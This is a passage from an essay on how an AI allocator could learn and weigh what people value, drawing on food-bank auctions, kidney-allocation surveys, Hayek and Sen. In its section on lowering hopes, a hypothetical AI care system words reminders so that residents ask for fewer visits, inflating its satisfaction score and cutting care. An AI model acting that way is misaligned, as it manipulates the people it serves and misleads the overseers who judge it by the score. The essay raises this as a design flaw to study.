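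A program could learn from thousands of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record. They would probably include the transcript and the outcome of the loan, but might leave out the handshake. The program would then work within that person's view of what matters, since "a reward function can't evaluate its own weights," as the Cosmos Institute puts it.

The council's formula shows why. With a weight of 2 on each care visit, the program buys only parcels, and switching to visits would cut the score from 5,000 to 4,000. With a weight of 3, it buys only visits, and switching to parcels would cut the score from 6,000 to 5,000. Whichever of these weights the council starts with, changing to the other would lead to purchases that score lower under the original weight.

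Part of this problem has a mechanical solution. If the council thinks that 2 and 3 are equally likely to be the right weight, the plan with only visits and the plan with only parcels both score 5,000 on average. If the program can first ask the residents and get a true answer, it will score 5,000 when the answer is 2 and 6,000 when the answer is 3, for an average of 5,500. Asking would be worthwhile even if it cost about £4,500 of the £50,000. For this to work, the program needs a formula that treats the weight as unknown and the residents' answers as evidence about it, but it doesn't need to care about anyone.

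That covers only uncertainty somebody thought to include. Suppose a storm cuts off the electricity for a week, so residents cannot cook the rice and dried beans in their parcels. The program delivers every parcel on time and reports an excellent score. It has no reason to ask about the weight on visits, and the answer would not help, because the parcels no longer feed anybody. A carer who found a resident chewing dry rice would see this at once.

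### Feeling, a stake, or asking again

The carer feels sorry for the resident, may worry about her job, and is in the room with someone who can tell her what is wrong. It isn't obvious which of these a program would need.

Caring about a harm is not enough to prevent it. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes a software developer who knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer may care about privacy and still see only a technical trade-off, because developers habitually treat such choices that way. Managers who would be alarmed may never learn how the store works. Gogoll argues that such failures persist even when everyone means well, because the relevant knowledge is spread across many people and no price signal brings it together.

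Feeling may not be necessary either. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, a severe critic of AI, distinguished judgement from the mere reckoning that computers do. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* reports that he described judgement as dispassionate but grounded in ethical commitment. On this view, machines lack a commitment to getting things right. In the power cut, an allocator with that commitment would treat a high score and hungry residents as a sign that something was wrong with the score.

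A personal stake is a less reliable substitute for commitment. The bank manager's reputation suffers if she approves a loan that fails, but probably not if she turns down a sound business that nobody hears of again. Her stake makes her attentive, but it may also make her too cautious, because it differs from the borrower's.

The Cosmos Institute considers the reply that a system might learn from experience and acquire something that works like a stake. It answers that the system might still not engage in the meeting as the manager does, and that her sensitivity comes from this engagement. But a borrower has reason to care about her decisions, however she makes them. If a program spotted troubled loans as well as she did, and was no more likely to refuse sound ones, the borrower would lose little by its lack of engagement. The Institute concedes that self-driving cars now do what Michael Polanyi,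 the philosopher of tacit knowledge, thought no theory of driving could replace, but argues that reading people is a different kind of task. That may be right, but comparing the program's decisions with the manager's would test it better than comparing their inner lives.

That leaves the ability to ask people again. In the power cut, a telephone number that residents could ring would have helped them more than giving the program feelings. Residents have to be able to report problems nobody had asked about, and somebody has to be able to change the formula in response.

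Asking people what they want does not always work. An ambulance service cannot consult everyone before it sends its last vehicle. People with advanced dementia may be unable to answer, and people not yet born cannot. When residents disagree, asking them again may not settle the matter. In such cases somebody has to judge on other people's behalf, so the allocator needs either good judgement of its own or a person it can refer the case to.

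### What the answer owes to metaethics

How far an allocator can rely on asking people also depends on what makes an outcome good. This is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value judgements are about and whether they can be true.

Mises thought that value depends on people's attitudes. In *Human Action*, he wrote that value is "within us", in the way a person reacts to his surroundings, and not in things. David Hume had defended a related view of morality in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), comparing virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind. A paint-shop machine can match a customer's curtains without seeing any colour, because its makers calibrated it to human eyesight. If Hume and Mises are right, an allocator likewise needs good information about people's attitudes but does not need attitudes of its own.

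If Mises is right, that information is hard to get. He held that a person's scale of values exists only in what she does, and that it changes from one moment to the next. The widow would then have no complete ranking for a planner to copy, only a history of choices. This would be a problem for human and machine planners alike, and a reason to let her go on choosing.

Other philosophers hold that some things are good whether or not anybody wants them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly. He thought it better that the beautiful one exist. If value does not depend on attitudes, an allocator could satisfy its residents and still allocate wrongly. Suppose they all agreed to leave an unpopular neighbour without food, and she was too ashamed to object. The allocator would need to know that this was wrong, and it could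 not learn that from a survey.

Philosophers disagree about whether anything without concerns of its own could know what morality requires. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink defended the possibility of an amoralist, a person who recognises moral requirements but is entirely unmoved by them. If such a person is possible, moral knowledge does not require moral concern.

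Michael Smith replied in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with the case of someone blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a device. People disagree about whether she has the concept of red, and Smith thought the amoralist's grasp of "right" equally doubtful. But even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that the amoralist makes no genuine moral judgements, not that her answers are wrong. An allocator that values nothing might still send food to the right house, just as the blind woman can hand a customer the right tin of paint.

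John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) raises a harder problem for a machine that values nothing. McDowell suggested that an outsider may be unable to detect what the things a community calls cruel, for example, have in common without some grasp of why the community cares about cruelty. An outsider who had only memorised past cases would then not know how to judge new ones. The power cut poses a very similar problem. But McDowell asked that the outsider be able to understand the concern, which may not require sharing it.

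The main point in dispute is therefore whether a system that feels nothing can make sense of a human concern. In *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?*, Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing to challenge the view that language models, because they do not think, cannot support work that takes judgement. A similar approach would suit allocation. One could give a system cases that its designers had not anticipated and compare its answers with those of people who know the residents well. The comparison would show how often a lack of concerns of its own leads the system to a bad allocation, though not whether it understands cruelty.

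### Where the valuing has to happen

The original claim is still partly right. Choosing the ends requires something that values outcomes, although working out what a plan gives up, forecasting demand and running an auction do not. Phelan and Kiesling are therefore right that people have to supply values. Somebody who cares about the result also has to be able to say that the formula no longer fits, and to decide for people who cannot be asked. Somebody must also be accountable for mistakes. Phelan notes that an entrepreneur who delegates a decision to a machine remains liable for it, which makes sense if a penalty means nothing to the machine.

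None of this requires the allocator itself to value anything. In the council's case, the residents who bid, the carer who reports the dry rice and the councillor who changes the formula could do the valuing. Giving the allocator its own wants could even make matters worse. If tests show that language models have preferences in some sense, those preferences may differ from the residents'. Similarly, the niece would be no better off if her trustee loved the piano more.

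Valuing becomes harder to separate from allocating as the scale grows. A councillor can check every weight in a small program and decide each unusual case personally. An AI planner for a whole economy would face far more unusual cases than people could review, so it would have to decide most of them without asking. To serve people well, it would need to judge new cases much as they would. Researchers have so far tested planning programs with fixed scores and invented economies, and these tests provide no evidence that an AI planner could do this.

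## How an allocator can find out what people value

An AI allocator can judge a new case as the people affected would only if it knows what they value. It could look at the prices they pay, watch what they choose, ask them, or predict their wishes from data about them and people like them. What it learns will depend heavily on the conditions under which they buy, choose or answer, beginning with how much money they have.

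### Prices and income

Suppose a shop has one heater left on a cold evening. A rich buyer with central heating offers £200 for it, to warm a conservatory she rarely uses. A poor buyer whose flat has no heating offers £40, all he can spare. These offers are their willingness to pay, the most money each would give up for the heater. An AI allocator that maximises willingness to pay gives the heater to the rich buyer.

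Both offers are honest. But the rich buyer gives up very little by spending £200, because she also hardly needs the next best thing she could buy with it. The £40 would have bought the poor buyer's food for the week.

Suppose their needs stay the same, but each now has a budget of 100 points a month, which they can spend on heaters, food and other goods but cannot exchange for money. The rich buyer bids 10 points and the poor buyer bids 70, so the poor buyer gets the heater.

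The points must have other uses. If they could be spent only on heaters and expired at midnight, both buyers would bid all 100, and the allocator would learn nothing about how much each values a heater.

Even when the points have other uses, they do not measure how much good the heater does. The bids show that the poor buyer would give up seven times as much of his budget for it. Concluding that he would gain more requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Whoever hands out equal points has roughly made that judgement by treating a point as worth the same to everyone. This seems fairer than treating pounds that way, but a man who needs both a heater and expensive medicine gets the same 100 points as his healthy neighbour.

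A government could also leave the shop alone and give the poor buyer money. People who think central planning is impossible can accept this, and Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) lists redistribution to the poor among the roles that their view leaves to governments. Giving him money would make the price of heaters reflect his need better, but still incompletely. If a shop sells a hundred heaters at £50, its owner learns that a hundred people were willing to pay at least £50 for one, but not how much more they would have paid, or whether the people who left without a heater didn't care about having one or were cold.

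### Observed choices

An allocator that can follow one person's choices over time can compare them with her budget. But those choices show only how she ranks the options that she had and knew about. A resident who takes a food parcel every week and never books a care visit may prefer parcels, but her choices would look the same if she wrongly believed that visits cost money or feared that a carer would report the state of her flat.

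An allocator can get better evidence by designing the choice people face. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 food banks across the United States, did this in 2005. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the change, describes it in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022).

Until then, Feeding America's head office offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of a queue. A food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received, compared with the need in its area. The office measured food by weight, so a pound of potatoes counted as much as a pound of pasta. It also could not see what each food bank already had in stock, most of which came from local donors, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank that had plenty of them.

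Under the new system, each food bank receives an allowance of "shares", a currency that it can spend only on food within the system. Food banks that serve more poor people get more shares. Twice a day, the food banks place sealed bids on truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Feeding America then redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

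Food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the queue. Small food banks got 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year.

This is good evidence that an allocator can learn valuations without relying on money incomes. The head office no longer needs to know what is on every shelf, because a manager with too many potatoes doesn't bid for more. But managers place the bids, and the families who eat the food may rank pasta and potatoes differently. Somebody also had to decide how many shares each food bank should get. And the system divides food that companies have already produced, so it doesn't show that an allocator could use bids to decide what to produce.

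### Equal budgets for AI agents

Food bank managers bid for food as part of their job, but most people would not want to spend their evenings bidding for heaters and care visits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, could do it for them. Each user would start with the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue of tasks. The agents might ask the user to approve larger bids.

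The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island through an auction in which each bids with the same number of clamshells. His test of a fair result was that nobody should envy anyone else's purchases and leftover currency. Suppose the poor buyer gets the heater for 40 points. He then has a heater and 60 points, while the rich buyer has her 100 points. Neither would swap, because she would lose 40 points to gain a heater worth 10 to her, and he would lose a heater worth 70 to him to gain 40 points.

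Agents with equal budgets can still differ in ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and concede that such agents might also bid more cleverly. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need another way to take part.

The agent also has to know how many points its user would give for a care visit. Like Parson's economic planner Max, the proposal relies on a personal assistant to learn this. The assistant would have to learn from the same kinds of choices and answers as any other allocator, although it might have many more of them.

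### Stated answers and the kidney studies

An allocator sometimes has no purchases to learn from. Almost no country lets patients buy kidneys, so researchers who want to know how people would ration kidneys have mostly asked them.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studies kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with each other. The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that a rationing policy should consider and four that it should not. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example. Health that depends on behaviour, such as drinking, came next, followed by general health. The researchers kept these three and dropped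 the rest, including whether a patient had dependants.

They then described eight fictional patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the kidney. To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *p* such that

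chance that a person chooses *i* over *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, so the model predicts that 1/1.24, or about 81 per cent, of people would choose the first patient.

These scores measure how reliably people prefer the first patient, not how strongly, so they don't show that she matters four times as much. If everyone thought her very slightly more deserving, everyone would choose her, and her score would be hundreds of times higher. Freedman and colleagues saw this problem, and they had also never asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. They therefore had the program maximize the number of transplants first and use the scores only to break ties.

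Even a tie-break made a large difference to some patients. In simulations covering five years, the standard program matched about 62 per cent of patients of every kind. With the tie-break, it matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. A set of nearly equal scores in the same order gave almost the same results, so a ranking was enough for this narrow job.

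In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people may decline to choose between two patients. They asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also ask for a coin flip, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

The more popular patients got 83 per cent of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, they got 77 per cent if each flip is counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89 per cent if flips are left out. If people asked for a coin only when two patients seemed equal to them, the 77 per cent should have matched the first group's 83 per cent.

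In one comparison, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. An allocator trained on the forced choices would learn to penalise a fourth drink, even though most people would not do so if they could flip a coin.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues tried several explanations for the coin flips. People might have flipped a coin because the patients were too alike, because both deserved the kidney too much to refuse either, or because each was better in some respects. No single explanation fitted everyone, so an allocator still has to find out why a person chose to flip a coin.

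The next problem is whether people give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this over ten sessions with a small group. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 comparisons between patients who differed in up to eight ways, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

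On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided, which is when an allocator most needs guidance.

Some people also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an allocator should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should probably follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices cannot show which explanation is right, and suggest collecting people's reasons as well. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used this approach in interviews with people who imagined themselves on a hospital committee writing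 the rules for kidney allocation.

These results come from members of the public judging invented patients. Only about a third of the people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study completed three sessions, so the findings describe that more persistent group. The participants also gave up nothing by answering, whereas a food bank that bids for pasta has fewer shares left for cereal. Real stakes might make people more careful, but a survey about who gets a kidney can't easily provide them.

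### Predictions from data

A program can try to fill the gaps by predicting what people would choose. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues trained programs on some of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. For one type of program, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's combined answers, and it predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the personal programs did.

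A current model would probably do better, but a person's consistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their answers. If a woman gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. To do better, it would have to work out what makes her answer differently.

Even a perfect forecast of outcomes may not settle how to value them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests programs that help to place kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a donor's kidney is normally supposed to offer it to patients in order of priority, through their transplant hospitals. Some kidneys are hard to place, and keeping to the order risks wasting them. Offering a kidney out of order may save it, but if this was unnecessary, it unfairly bypasses the patients at the top of the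 list.

The study assigns a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order, and a cost of β (beta) to moving one that did not need it. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a kidney is hard to place as *p*. Keeping it in order then has an average cost of *p*, and moving it has an average cost of β(1 − *p*). The program should move the kidney when

*p* > β / (1 + β)

With β = 1, it moves any kidney that is more likely than not to be hard to place, while with β = 4 it waits until the chance is above 80 per cent. More data on past kidneys would improve the estimate of *p*, but somebody has to choose β, because it expresses how bad it is to pass over a patient compared with risking the loss of a kidney.

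### Knowledge that does not travel

Prices, choices, answers and forecasts can help a central allocator only if they reach it in time and in a usable form. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of this information never will. Experts can collect scientific knowledge, but he focused on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples included a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about opportunities that last only a few days. Their knowledge is useful only if they can act on it quickly.

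Hayek thought that statistics could not replace this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter to a decision. A table of spare shipping capacity, for example, would not help a merchant who needs space on one particular ship on Thursday.

Prices let people with different local knowledge coordinate without sharing all of it. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and firms that use tin economise without needing to know which happened. Hayek concluded that society should leave decisions to the people who know the circumstances, and use prices to connect them. Acemoglu (2023), in *AI Central Planning versus Decentralization*, reads this as an argument for decentralisation in general, which would make it a warning about powerful companies as well as state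 planners.

Hayek's shipper could tell a planner about his half-empty steamer if the planner asked in time, but tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi pointed out that we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how.

He also gave the example of riding a bicycle. When a cyclist starts to tip, she steers into a curve. For a given tilt, the sharpness of that curve must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and memorising it would not teach anyone to ride.

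Valuations can also be tacit. The widow in the council example might know immediately whether she would swap this week's parcels for a care visit, but not how many parcels a visit is generally worth to her. The kidney researchers partly avoided this problem by asking people to choose between patients instead of asking them for weights.

Machine learning similarly avoids the need to put tacit knowledge into words. A program can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone writing down the rule. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of a barrier than it was when Polanyi wrote, at least where people leave enough examples. A planner would still have to obtain those examples, and an opportunity such as the half-empty steamer may be gone by then.

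### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model what happens if AI makes local knowledge transferable. A café company, for example, might have a headquarters and two local managers. Each of the three decides how much effort to invest before knowing how things will turn out. A manager might spend months learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Later, they share the proceeds according to what each contributes. A manager who owns her café could still earn something if she fell out with headquarters, so she has more reason to make the effort.

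Suppose first that nobody can transfer what a manager knows. Headquarters can own her café, but the café produces nothing without her knowledge. Owning both cafés therefore gives headquarters no advantage when only one manager cooperates, and it weakens the managers' incentives because neither can earn anything alone. Local ownership does better, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

Now suppose that AI systems can record the managers' knowledge, so that headquarters can own it along with the cafés. The result then depends on two numbers:

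- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It measures how many times more a little extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. It is never less than 1.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy. It is the extra output that a manager's effort produces when she runs her café alone, as a fraction of what the same effort would produce if she ran it with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

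Call the extra output from running one café with headquarters *v*. The share-out rule, known as the Shapley value, imagines the three parties joining one at a time and averages what each adds over all six possible orders. In three of the six, the manager joins before headquarters and can add only what she produces alone. In one, she joins headquarters while the other manager is still absent. In the remaining two, she joins last, and who owns the cafés makes no difference. The parts of her incentive that depend on ownership are therefore:

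central ownership: λ*v* / 6

local ownership: *v* / 6 + α*v* / 2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If managers can produce half as much alone, λ has to exceed 2.5. If they can produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α, and sometimes even when it doesn't.

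Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it learns. In a version with three similar cafés and α = 0.5, λ has to exceed 6 if headquarters can process information from only one café, but 2 if it can process information from all three. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to favour centralisation both by making knowledge transferable and by increasing how much headquarters can process.

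They point to companies that centralised long before current AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and managers at its head office decided what each store would stock. These cases make the argument plausible for a chain of shops, but neither gives a measurement of λ or α.

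Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also move outwards from the centre. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is held by headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. An AI system that gave café owners those headquarters skills might let them leave the franchise. He adds that AI may spread quickly, since 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they still expect ownership to be central where coordination matters enough. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

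Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm. There is good reason for doubt, because the model takes the value of output as given. A café company can measure its output in money because customers decide what to pay for coffee. The model can then be used to determine who should own the cafés, but not whether the neighbourhood would be better off with a care centre. A planner for a whole economy would have no outside customers whose payments could settle that question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that preferences are a form of knowledge, which machines may always struggle to learn perfectly. Forecasts work less well for people with unusual tastes, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this weakness to shrink as AI improves.

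### Discovery through trade

Peter Boettke thinks better machines would not solve the planner's problem. In *Markets and Machines*, he and Giguère argue that trade creates prices, so a planner cannot gather them like facts about the weather. When buyers compete for lithium, their bids create the price, which then gives people a reason to use less lithium or look for substitutes. Similarly, Boettke and Giguère argue that markets reveal what people value by letting entrepreneurs test ideas and bear the losses.

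An allocator can create a setting in which people reveal prices. Boettke and Giguère say that prices emerge from exchanges based on private property and freedom of contract, which is right about bidding but goes too far about ownership. Feeding America's prices came from real bids and did not exist beforehand, yet the charity issued the currency, decided how much each food bank got, and took back what the food banks spent. Creating such a setting is easier for donated pasta than for lithium, where the bidders also have to decide what to build with it.

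The claim about preferences is harder to answer, and the Sony Walkman is a good test of it. When Sony launched the portable cassette player in 1979, retailers doubted anybody would want a tape machine that could not record. Sales were slow in the first month, but the initial 30,000 sold out by the end of the second. No record of earlier purchases could have shown how much people wanted one. Asking them might not have helped either, since hardly anyone had walked down a street listening to their own music.

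So some valuations do not exist until people have something to value, but the Walkman example does not show that only trade can create them. Sony had young people walk around Tokyo offering passers-by a chance to listen, and a passer-by could discover that she loved it without buying anything. If she then bought one, her purchase showed what she would give up for it. An AI planner could copy both steps by making a trial batch, letting people use it, and watching how many points they bid. Whether the planner should count wishes that its own products created is a separate question.

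Deciding to make the trial batch would be harder. A planner that ranked projects by forecast demand would probably have put the Walkman near the bottom, because its data would have come from people who had never tried one. Sony could go ahead without persuading the retailers or its competitors, and would have borne the loss if it had been wrong. A planner could reserve some resources for projects it would reject based on its forecasts, and let many separate teams choose those projects. That might work, but it would hand part of the economy back to people with local knowledge and hunches. Even Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to favour centralisation overall, think local decisions may have the advantage in periods of innovation.

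## Whether to count preferences, needs or reasons

An AI allocator that knew exactly what everyone wanted could try to satisfy people's preferences as fully as its resources allowed. That doesn't settle whether it should, because people can want things that harm them, and they can learn to want very little.

### The case for preferences

A widow who cannot get into the bath alone knows better than any official how much she minds a stranger helping her undress, and she is the one who has to live with the decision. Her preferences are therefore usually good evidence of what would be good for her.

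A person's preferences would deserve some weight even if she were a poor judge of her own good. An official who overrules her because he has a better theory of the good life treats her as someone to manage. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what she wants.

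Counting preferences also means a society doesn't have to agree on how to live. An allocator can send one resident a prayer mat and another a case of beer without deciding which of them lives better. This matters most for an AI planner, because a mistake in its theory of the good would affect everybody at once.

Harsanyi wanted to count people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. If a resident refuses care visits only because she wrongly believes that they cost money, her true preference is to accept them. Harsanyi also left out preferences that come from malice or envy.

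But somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and which states of mind are fit. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences cannot settle this, so every such repair relies on an outside judgement about what is good for people. They are right, though the judgement is sometimes very small. For example, telling a resident that visits are free assumes very little about what is good for people.

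### Wants shaped by hardship and duty

Better information does not help someone who has learned to expect little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in Bengal were generally worse off. An allocator that assigned doctors based on these reports would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

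The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to wants that shrink without the person noticing, not to all adaptation. A painter who goes blind may deliberately take up the piano and come to love it, and it would be insulting to tell him that his new wants do not count. An allocator that has information only about people's wants cannot distinguish deliberate adaptation from the kind that people don't notice.

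People also choose things they do not want for themselves. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

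Sen used cases like this to separate sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if she helps a stranger because his pain upsets her, so that helping makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks it right, even though it leaves her worse off. An allocator that infers what is good for people from their choices would conclude that the polite boy likes small apples. It would make the same mistake about a resident who turns down a care visit because her neighbour needs it more, and might offer her fewer visits next year.

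Sen suggested that a person can rank the same options in several ways, such as by her own welfare or by what she thinks she ought to do, and can also rank those rankings. On this view, the resident's refusal would show what she thinks is right, and the allocator would have to ask her separately what she needs.

### Raising satisfaction by lowering hopes

An allocator can also change what people want. Suppose the council lets an AI system run its home care. A hundred residents each hope for five visits a week, but the budget pays for only three each. The council measures satisfaction as visits received divided by visits hoped for, so the score starts at 60 per cent.

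Meeting everyone's hopes would take 200 more visits a week and cost £5,000. But the system also writes the reminders that residents get on their phones. It tries various wordings and finds that residents who read "most people your age manage well with three" soon hope for only three. The score rises to 100 per cent at almost no cost. If the council also rewards savings, the system has a reason to send messages that bring hopes down to two visits, which would let it cancel 100 visits a week and save £2,500 with the score still at 100 per cent.

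The messages might even be true. By the end, every resident gets as many visits as she wants, and some have stopped washing.

The council could score the system against residents' original hopes. That would return the score to 60 per cent with three visits and 40 per cent with two. But it would also count a resident as deprived if she had learned to bathe alone through physiotherapy and now wanted fewer visits. It would also leave out anyone who discovered that she loved the Walkman only after trying one.

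A better test is whether the resident would accept the change if she knew how it had come about. The woman who had physiotherapy presumably would, but a woman who learned that the system had picked a message because it made people ask for less presumably wouldn't. But a system that is good at changing people's hopes may also be good at getting them to approve of the change.

The council's safest course is probably to let somebody else write the messages. An AI planner for a whole economy could not separate the two jobs so easily, because whatever it produces will affect what people want next.

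### Experience, capabilities and needs

Another option is to measure something that does not fall when people's hopes fall. One candidate is experienced wellbeing, or how people feel from moment to moment. Residents could answer prompts on their phones about how they feel several times a day, or rate how they felt during each episode of the previous day.

These ratings can differ from what people choose. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial began the same way, but the volunteers then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When they had to repeat one of the trials, about two-thirds chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but was less painful at the end.

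An allocator that counted experience would have given them the shorter trial. It might also detect that residents with two visits a week were miserable, whatever they hoped for. But feelings adapt to hardship too, and a system that maximised pleasant feelings would have some reason to sedate people. Robert Nozick made the general objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

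Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten more. A system that used capabilities would record whether the widow can wash when she wants to, leave the house and see her friends. The reassuring messages would not improve any of these. Capabilities are harder to measure, though, because a record that she never goes to choir practice does not show whether she could have gone.

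Somebody also has to decide which capabilities count. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment, and argued that every citizen is owed a minimum level of each. Sen preferred to leave the list to public discussion. Both approaches again rely on a theory of the good, but a fairly modest one, because the widow gets the means to have a bath and may decide not to have it.

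Basic needs are narrower still. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an AI system built to serve endless economic growth would not serve wellbeing. They want the economy to provide enough for everyone within planetary boundaries, the environmental limits of a safe range for human activity. They say humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. They would also replace optimising with satisficing, which means looking for a plan that is good enough instead of the highest-scoring one.

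In the two-good economy from earlier, a parcel and a visit together use 3 units of labour and 3 of materials. Suppose people need at least 30 parcels and 30 visits, and nature can safely supply 100 units of materials. Meeting those needs takes 90 units of labour and 90 of materials. An allocator could stop there, whereas an optimiser would continue until labour or materials ran out.

O'Neill and colleagues also want caps on resource use, because efficiency alone may not reduce it. If somebody invents a parcel that needs half the materials, firms may make more parcels. A cap limits total use however efficient production becomes.

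Needs and limits can conflict, however. If the safe supply of materials were only 80 units, no plan could meet all the needs, and the list of needs would not show whose should go unmet. With 100 units, several plans are good enough, and somebody still has to pick one. Needs are a good minimum, but they leave much for the council to decide.

### Recording what people attend to

An allocator built with today's usual methods would probably count preferences by default. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. Only 3 per cent had a "thick" account, which describes values as part of the life and society of the people who hold them.

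The last figure is the least reliable. At least two people coded each paper, and they agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether it used preferences or principles, but only 53 per cent on whether its account of values was thick or thin. The sample also leaned towards preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite four influential ones, most of which are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback. The review therefore describes one large branch of the field.

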